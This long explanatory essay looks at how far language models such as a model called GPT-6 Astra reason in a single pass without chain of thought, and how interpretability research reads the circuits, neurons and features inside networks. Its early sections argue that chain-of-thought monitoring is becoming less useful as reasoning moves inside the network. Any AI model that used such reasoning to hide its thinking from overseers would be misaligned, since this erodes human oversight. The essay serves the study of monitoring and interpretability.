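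In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol answered 24 short prompts, most of them new multi-hop questions, without chain of thought. Each model answered every prompt at least 20 times, giving 540 answers per model, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Astra was never less accurate than Sol.

Four of the questions form a series. The easiest names Belgrade and asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor its airport is named after. The others make the model work out the city first:

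| The question starts from | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The capital furthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same capital, with the river given only as the longest through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same again, with Ulm given only as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The difference between Astra's 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the drop to 20% is too large for that. Einstein's birthplace is a well-known fact, so the length of the chain seems to matter, not just the difficulty of the facts. But these are repeated answers to a handful of questions, so the percentages may not hold for other questions with chains of the same length.

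### More reasoning from a similar depth

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found an even larger jump in mathematics. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the results, reports that without writing down any working, Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models the institute tested reached at most about six minutes. At the rate Ward and colleagues measured, an increase of that size would have taken nearly three years, although the two sets of tasks are different.

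This is surprising because Astra is reportedly not much deeper than older models. Just before its release, The Information reported that Astra uses a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 could answer fewer than one in ten of the two-hop questions.

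Part of the explanation may be that GPT-4 is the wrong comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They note that even a doubling would equal years of growth in ordinary transformers.

Besides adding steps, the loop may help a model look up facts. If a model stores facts in its early layers, a second trip through those layers gives it another chance to look one up, using what it worked out on the first trip. Extra layers at the end would add the same depth without giving access to those facts again. This fits the finding that models follow longer chains when the prompt supplies the facts. But the evidence is indirect, and OpenAI has said that its use of recurrent depth was not responsible for the change.

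Better training could raise performance without any change in depth. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and fourteen colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that reasoning without chain of thought improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next token. Some changes to the architecture also improved this reasoning, so the loop remains a possible contributor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong essay, also reports a strong correlation between lower perplexity and reasoning without chain of thought. The link makes sense because people often write a conclusion without the steps that led to it, and a model has to do some of that missing work within a pass to predict the conclusion well.

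The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka argues against attributing Astra's shorter chains of thought to the loop. In an article published in Chinese translation by 华尔街见闻 as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he suggests that a stronger model writes fewer reasoning steps because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer. This could well explain why Astra writes less when it is free to reason, but it doesn't explain how Astra can answer five-step questions without writing any reasoning.

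Opaque serial depth is only an upper limit on serial computation, and the multi-hop results suggest that earlier models were far below it. They often failed to chain two or three memorised facts in a single pass, even though the pass contained thousands of arithmetic steps. Models can therefore improve a great deal by using their existing depth better. The measure is more useful for separating ordinary transformers from designs such as COCONUT, whose depth can be a thousand times greater, than for ranking models whose depths differ by less than a factor of two.

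### How much still has to pass through text

Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect the trend to continue, and conclude that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. draganover notes that Anthropic has also published perplexity scores for its models, and that both companies are discussing how to move beyond monitoring the chain of thought. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

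Astra can solve, without writing anything, some mathematics problems that take a strong student 40 minutes, which are hard by most standards. This weakens one objection to the pessimistic argument, that long chains of dependent steps can run through readable text. The objection still holds for work that takes a skilled person many hours, which is far beyond anything these tests show models doing in one pass. But the amount of reasoning that models must write out is shrinking even without a large increase in depth, and latent reasoning could reduce it much further.

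Reasoning can remain understandable when it moves inside the network. If Astra answers the Einstein question one step at a time, its intermediate features stand for a city, a river, a capital, an inventor and a number, all of which people can name. But a correct answer doesn't show whether Astra takes those steps, because Astra might combine several or use a shortcut.

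## What trained networks are found to build layer by layer

Researchers who look inside trained networks and trace one behaviour at a time have repeatedly found chains of intermediate features, though most are only a few steps long. Signs of such chains are much weaker in studies that average over whole layers and many prompts.

### Curves, dogs and cars

The earliest detailed examples come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, neuron by neuron. Some neurons in its early layers detect curves. Each responds to curves in one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels, and takes most of its input from simpler detectors of lines and curves.

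The weights between an early curve detector and a later one form a 5 × 5 grid, with one weight for each relative position. When the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights trace the shape of the curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, and the pattern rotates with the later neuron's preferred orientation.

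Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested this reading in *Curve Circuits* (2021) by building curve detectors with hand-set weights. These detectors responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. The learned neurons also have many smaller weights that nobody has explained.

A circuit that detects dog heads runs through four layers. One pathway responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, and each suppresses the other. Later neurons combine the two pathways and respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced this circuit, because a cruder detector could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

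The car detector sits in a middle-to-late layer. Window features excite it at the top of its field of view and wheel features excite it at the bottom. The feature is easy to read in this layer, where the network composes it. In the next layer, the network spreads it over several neurons that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. This superposition makes the feature harder to read, even though the network has not composed it into a more complex concept.

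### Three circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for similar circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, so instead of analyzing neurons directly, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's feedforward layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once.

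For each prompt, they drew a graph of the active features and how strongly each one raised or lowered the others. They removed the weak links and grouped features with related meanings. The graph describes the substitute, so they tested it by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

The first prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together promote "Austin". Haiku also uses a shortcut alongside this route.

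When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This swap is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced "Sacramento".

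The second case was rhyme. Given a line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break before the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for rhyming words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features affected the last word of the line and the word "like", which led up to it in "like a starving rabbit".

In 25 other poems, the researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. In the original poem, such interventions worked only at the line break. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

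To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses two pathways in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, because a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku instead described the standard school method of carrying the one. The circuit contains composed features, but much of its computation runs in parallel rather than in a long chain.

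Haiku reuses the last-digit features in longer calculations. One is active when the model predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers substituted the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. Similarly, for (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 but also feed later features that lead to 27.

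All these features have short descriptions, such as "Texas" or "the sum ends in 5", but Lindsey and colleagues chose these cases because the method worked. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it misses a crucial link in a circuit for finding the opposite of "small", which works by changing what the model attends to. The prompts that gave no insight may involve features nobody could describe, or ordinary features that the method failed to capture.

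### Hierarchies that come from the dictionary

Learned dictionaries of features, including sparse autoencoders and transcoders, can also introduce structure that the network doesn't have. They are trained to reproduce activations with little total activity, and other features can sometimes do that with less activity than the network's own.

Suppose a network represents "animal" as one direction of length 1 and "dog" as another at right angles to it. Every dog is an animal, so the network's vector for a dog is the sum of the two. A dictionary containing the network's two features describes a dog using both, each with strength 1, for a total activity of 2. A dictionary with an item that points along the sum uses only that item, with strength √2, or about 1.4. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has lower total activity, so training favours it.

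In the sparser dictionary, the "animal" item does not activate on dogs because the "dog" item already covers what dogs share with other animals. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone reading the dictionary would find a feature for "animals other than dogs", which the network never computes.

Feature splitting happens when researchers train larger dictionaries on the same activations. A "dog" item may split into items for different breeds, so dictionaries of increasing size form a tree from general concepts to specific ones. The tree may reflect real relations between the concepts, but all its items describe the same layer, so it isn't evidence that the network computes the specific features from the general ones.

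A dictionary can also combine features that the network keeps separate. If the network codes ten colours and ten shapes with 20 features, a large dictionary can reduce its activity by having an item for each of the 100 combinations. "Green square" then appears in the dictionary as a single composed feature.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists splitting and absorption among the drawbacks of learned dictionaries. It instead studies the neurons of Meta's open-weight, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. Its main test is subject-verb agreement. For example, "The athlete that the managers" should continue with "like", and "The athlete that the manager" with "likes".

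Researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average activity. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 reproduced it almost perfectly. Circuits were a hundred times larger when they measured the output of the feedforward layers, where the signals of many neurons have already mixed. The apparent size of a circuit can therefore depend heavily on which units researchers measure.

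Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas study. They found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and changing the activity of these neurons changed the model's answer. Because the state step appears in a second model and was found without a learned dictionary, it is unlikely to be an artefact of Haiku's transcoder. This result does not settle whether most single neurons are legible.

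### Half the layers of Llama 3.1 70B

Naming capitals and matching verbs to subjects are easy tasks. If harder tasks need longer chains, a model should use more layers on harder prompts. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for this pattern, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and did not find it.

One of their methods was layer skipping. They ran a prompt normally, then again with one layer removed, so the residual stream passed that point unchanged. They compared what each later layer added in the two runs. A large difference means the later layer depended on the skipped one.

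Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later layers' contributions considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it still affected the model's prediction at that token. When the researchers skipped layers only at earlier tokens, skipping those in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They concluded that the second half mostly refines the prediction of the current token and doesn't compute results for later use.

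Results from the logit lens support this. The method applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. From about the middle of the network onward, the top candidates increasingly matched those in the final prediction.

Residual erasure tests how deep into the network the information at a particular token still affects the prediction. Csordás and colleagues replaced that token's vector at one layer with an average vector and checked whether the prediction changed. If the model worked through a sum in order, numbers that enter the calculation later should remain important in later layers. Instead, all the numbers stopped mattering at about the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues took this as a sign that the model wasn't composing, but a network that added several numbers in parallel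 would produce the same pattern. The results were less clear on a two-step factual question.

They also calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by importance:

depth score = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + L·e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L).

Here L is the number of layers and eₗ measures how much skipping layer l affects later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of steps in factual questions.

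Finally, they compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, one with 28 layers and the other with 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the deeper model's residual stream from the shallower model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as the middle layers of each model. The deeper model seemed to do the same things in smaller steps, since new kinds of computation in its extra layers should have been hard to predict. This comparison used a single pair of models, and a map can have a low average error while missing features that are rarely active.

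### What the averages can miss

Most of these experiments used ten random problems from a set of school mathematics questions, and the depth scores used 20 examples per level. If a circuit is active on one prompt in a hundred, there is a 90% chance that none of ten prompts will activate it. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect in their skipping experiments instead of the average, because some late layers might matter only rarely. But this only helps if at least one prompt activates the circuit.

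The depth score can also barely change when a rare circuit does appear. Suppose the first 40 of 80 layers are equally important and the rest have no importance, which gives a score of 20.5. If a harder question also makes layer 60 as important as any of the first 40, the score rises only to 21.5.

Using the same layers for easy and hard questions doesn't rule out composition. The steps from Dallas to Austin could easily fit into the first 40 layers, and so could a somewhat longer chain. Models often fail questions with several steps when they can't write out the steps, and a chain the model never completes can't show up as extra depth.

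The results also varied between models. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently, while layers from about the 40th onward used many of the early layers' results. Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps. Among 132 base models, deeper ones performed better even after the researchers controlled for width. These exceptions make it unlikely that the pattern in Llama is a general limit on transformers.

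In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended the analysis to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of layers that did more than refine the output stayed roughly constant across model sizes. It also changed little between common-sense questions, school mathematics and competition mathematics, or when models were trained to write long chains of thought. The result for long chains of thought fits the idea that reasoning models improve by writing more steps rather than by doing more in each pass.

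Hu and colleagues describe their measures as somewhat unstable. For the 32-billion-parameter base model, one measure gives an effective depth of 43 to 46 of its 64 layers, and another gives 59 to 61. For a small reasoning model, a third measure gives 20 layers on one task, 24 on another, and one on the remaining task.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that earlier studies defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. Their own test uses short family stories that require the model to combine two to ten relationships into a one-word answer. In one story, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is her son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother and Juan is Adrian's brother, so Juan is Kenneth's grandson.

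In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers to the easier stories began to emerge several layers earlier than answers to the harder ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Models also generally began moving information between tokens earlier when the story was longer. Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence that pretrained models adjust their use of depth. The evidence became clearer when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the task, but those models then did worse on stories longer than any in their training data.

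A more basic problem is that some measures of effective depth can be low even when no layer is idle. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, study a measure based on how similar the residual stream is from layer to layer. It equals the number of layers if all the states are unrelated, and 1 if they are all the same. But the residual stream is a running total, so nearby states share most of their content. Even if every layer added something unrelated to the rest, the measure would be only 2L/(L + 1) for L layers, or 1.97 for a 64-layer model. Measured values for models with at least 7 billion parameters lie between 1.15 and 2.30.

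Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure directly how much layers depend on one another. Let h be the residual stream, and let gᵢ and gⱼ be what two successive layers add to it. The joint effect of the two layers is

gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h),

which is the change in the second layer's contribution caused by the first. If the layers worked independently, it would be zero. For longer runs of layers, Kim and Lim subtract everything that smaller groups of those layers can explain, leaving only what requires them all. For six layers, this takes 64 combinations.

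They tracked this quantity during the training of seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the largest Pythia model, the joint effect of two neighbouring layers grew from 0.30 to 0.54 times the size of the last layer's contribution. For six layers, it grew from 0.02 to 1.40 times. For every model and every number of layers they tested, removing the joint effect damaged the model's predictions more than removing a random vector of the same size.

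Training therefore creates computation that depends on several layers acting together. In a smaller Pythia model, this computation was concentrated in the early-to-middle layers, which fits the finding that most of the building in Llama happens in the first half of its layers. But Kim and Lim used ordinary encyclopedia text rather than problems of increasing difficulty. Their measure also doesn't identify the features involved, so it provides evidence of composition but doesn't show whether people could understand the composed features.

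The importance of late layers also depends on the task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that the effect of removing layers depends on the model, the task and the performance measure. Shallow layers mattered most for retrieving information, while middle-to-deep layers were essential for reasoning and for generating text.

### Looking ahead in chess

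Chess offers harder problems whose answers researchers can check. The engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer that has one vector for each of the 64 squares and chooses a move in a single pass.

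Jenner and colleagues tested whether a chess network uses a later move in a sequence when it chooses the first one. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a smaller, weaker one does not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A player can find the knight move by noticing that the rook can later reach h4.

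They made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that affected the network's choice of move. Then they ran the original position but replaced one square's vector with the vector from the changed position. Doing this at layer 10 for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the network's preference for the correct first move by an average amount that would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the largest effect from any other square was equivalent to a fall from 50% to only about 37%.

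One attention head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking that single connection, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. A simple probe trained to read the third move from the network's activations was right 92% of the time.

The network therefore computes a feature for a future move and uses it to choose the present one, on puzzles that a weaker network fails to solve. The feature is also easy to describe. These results don't show that every strong chess network must work this way. The selection of puzzles also favoured forcing lines. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, and the effects were weaker when it landed elsewhere. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding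 the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead, but this varies greatly with the position.

The chess network also makes much more use of its last layers than Llama seems to. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to read a move from each layer, then held a tournament between the resulting players:

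| Layers completed | Playing strength (Elo) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 351 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1,082 |
| 12 | 1,117 |
| 13 | 1,356 |
| 14 | 1,670 |
| 15 | 2,268 |

Half the strength on this scale comes from the last three layers. By the usual Elo formula, the player that stops one layer early would score about 3% against the full network. Some of the gap may arise because the last layers convert information into a form the output step can use, so the table may understate what earlier layers have worked out.

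On some puzzles, earlier layers find a solution that the full network then rejects. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such puzzles, most of them involving sacrifices. The signs of look-ahead were still present, but the late layers increasingly favoured safer play. When the researchers pushed the network's activations away from that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Someone who understood the look-ahead circuit but not the preference for safer play would have predicted the wrong move.

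## Whether people can read composed features

Researchers have traced circuits whose features have short descriptions, but mostly in cases where their methods worked. Measuring how much of a network people can read requires samples that nobody picked for clarity. For years, such samples suggested that most neurons were unreadable, but in 2026 several researchers argued that the field had been misreading them.

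### Why neurons looked unreadable

A well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a similar neuron in a small language model, which is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

The superposition hypothesis explains such neurons as a side effect of compression. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay for general readers, describes how two neurons could hold five concepts. In an idealised version, the two neurons' activations are the axes of a graph, and each concept is an arrow of length 1 from the origin, with the arrows spaced 72° apart. The reading for a concept is how far the activations extend along its arrow. If only one concept is active, its reading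 is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out the right one. But if two concepts that aren't neighbours are active together, each reads only 0.19 and the inactive concept between them reads 0.62, so the network detects the inactive concept and misses the two active ones.

Both neurons also look polysemantic, because each helps code several concepts. But the five concepts could all be simple, so this kind of opacity doesn't come from composition. A tool that recovered the arrows would remove this opacity.

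Sparse autoencoders were meant to be that tool, and they had some success on InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that they revealed curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. These results fit the superposition hypothesis but don't prove it, since a sparse autoencoder can also split things that the network keeps together.

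Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2024 that what he calls the strong feature hypothesis is probably false. The hypothesis, which work on sparse autoencoders often assumed, is that a network only operates on features and that people can understand each feature on its own. If it were true, a long enough list of features would describe the whole network.

A feature can have a clear job without matching anything in the input or output. For example, a network might repeat an internal procedure and count the repetitions, as a loop in a computer program does. People would struggle to identify this counter from the texts that activate it, because its meaning comes from its role in that procedure. Deeply composed features seem especially likely to be like this.

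People can name a feature without knowing how the network computes it. A network with a feature for Arabic might recognise the language by its alphabet alone, or it might also use grammar, which would take a very different computation.

Smith also argues that a system can act on knowledge that no feature represents. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it chooses a move because a long search found better positions after that move, the reason may not be stored in any single place in the system. Even a correct list of features would then omit the reason.

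These examples show that a list of features could be incomplete, but not how much it would miss in a real language model. Smith still thinks finding features is useful, particularly for identifying examples of worrying behaviour. The method is much less suited to proving that a model has no such behaviour.

### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata, one of the researchers who made the older case, now rejects much of it. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the network whose circuits Cammarata helped trace. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

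Cammarata first reinterprets the best-known examples. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata found that a neuron responding to both cars and cats detects a V shape they share. In another example, a car detector's signal seemed to spread over dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata had assumed that later neurons would recover the car signal from that combination, but Cammarata now reports that none do. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit in which a network stores and recovers a feature this way.

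Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames problems with the architecture, which weak interpretability tools made look worse. Designers have since changed architectures to help deep layers learn better. With such changes but the same model size and training data, Cammarata found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

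The features in the last layer have the most computation behind them, so if composition made features opaque, they should be the hardest to read. But an image classifier's last layer feeds into labels that people chose, such as breeds of dog, so its features are especially likely to match human concepts. The result is weaker evidence about systems that learn without such labels.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds. This differs from the superposition hypothesis, under which a smaller network should pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

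### How "iy" became "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from its existing ones during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", but the neuron's history explains why it responds to both.

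This kind of mixture is less worrying than superposition because the things that share a neuron are connected in some way that researchers can look for. But it also makes "related" a loose standard. Most pairs of ideas can be connected in enough steps, and someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

The estimate for language models depends on this judgement. Neurons in many recent models can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

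Earlier surveys had found almost the opposite. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable that year by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since, so the contrast doesn't show how much more legible the networks themselves have become.

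Cammarata warns against taking the 90% figure too literally, because it depends on how many weak activations researchers include. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A tool that looked only at the preceding text also attributed unrelated functions to this neuron, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, but this estimate comes from relatively small samples.

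Even a small share of unexplained poles can matter. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2 to 4% would be 40,000 to 80,000. In a circuit of 200 poles, the same share would be four to eight, and an explanation of the circuit could fail at any one of them.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

A description can sound right without being accurate, so *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests whether descriptions predict what neurons do. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts.

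They first measured how many activations the model needs. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neuron activations in a layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If the loss started at 2, a 2.9% rise would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

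To find out what a neuron does, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues judged a description by what another model could do with it:

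- Given a passage, the model had to say whether the neuron would be active. It was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text.
- It had to predict the neuron's activation at each token. When the researchers used these predictions in place of strong activations, they recovered 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- It had to write text that would activate the neuron. Its texts produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

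The writing test is impressive, because a vague description would be unlikely to help a model beat 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. The detection test is easier, since random passages usually have nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Its accuracy could also mislead in practice. If a neuron were active in 1% of passages, and the model misjudged 5% of the active passages and 5% of the inactive ones, about 84% of the passages it flagged would be false alarms.

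The descriptions work best where activations are strongest, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Tigges and colleagues show that these activations also have most of the influence on the model's output, so it is reasonable to focus on them. But average loss gives little weight to rare situations, so a weak activation that prevents one serious mistake in a million tokens would hardly affect it.

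### One neuron that adds "John"

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by looking at what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead look at what it adds to the residual stream. Each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result. The inputs that activate it can vary widely, but its output is always a multiple of that vector, pointing the opposite way when the activation is negative.

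Their work, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description of the neuron's inputs missed this, and a list of those inputs alone looks like an arbitrary mixture.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so a researcher doesn't need a new dictionary for every layer.

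Models store facts across many neurons, so changing an answer usually requires changing many of them. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, which makes it easier to interpret. A person still has to combine the neurons' contributions to see why the model gives one answer rather than another.

These results don't rule out superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons of the feedforward (MLP) layers. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression more, and that using superposition everywhere would create too much interference. That would explain how neurons can be readable while the vector they all write to is not. This view fits the finding by Arora and colleagues that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse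 autoencoders do.

### More neurons to read in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The same pattern appeared in all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token:

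| Family | Parameters | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

A person reading one neuron per second without a break would need more than three days to read the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model uses for a single token. Most of that reading would be unnecessary for a narrow question. For example, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce Llama's choice between "like" and "likes". But explaining everything a model does takes more reading as models grow, even if every neuron is clear.

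inneratom-ai also questions how far the original result applies. The figure of 320 neurons leaves out an expert that the model uses for every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the Goodfire rule, though ranking all of them together reduces the share it needs to 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, for example, the neurons there will respond mostly to legal text, even if they would also respond to other inputs. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from grouping the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't tested this in the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less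 on the token itself.

How easily people can read features may also depend on the test data. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests harder ones, including gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and random patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. They also propose that an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

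testingthewaters reports no experiment, so this is a gap in the evidence rather than a contrary result. It is an important gap for hard tasks. Features that a model uses only on difficult problems will be rare in ordinary text, and a random sample of neurons and passages could easily miss the cases where they matter.

### Readable parts with misleading connections

A person who could read every feature would still need to know how the features affect one another. They would naturally look at the weights, but some large weights have no useful function. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows this in a one-layer transformer.

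The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by adding "E" after "IN". Three routes through the network contribute to this prediction, and each gives its highest score to a different wrong answer (" Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"). "E" has the highest total because all three routes give it a fairly high score, so reading any one route alone would be misleading.

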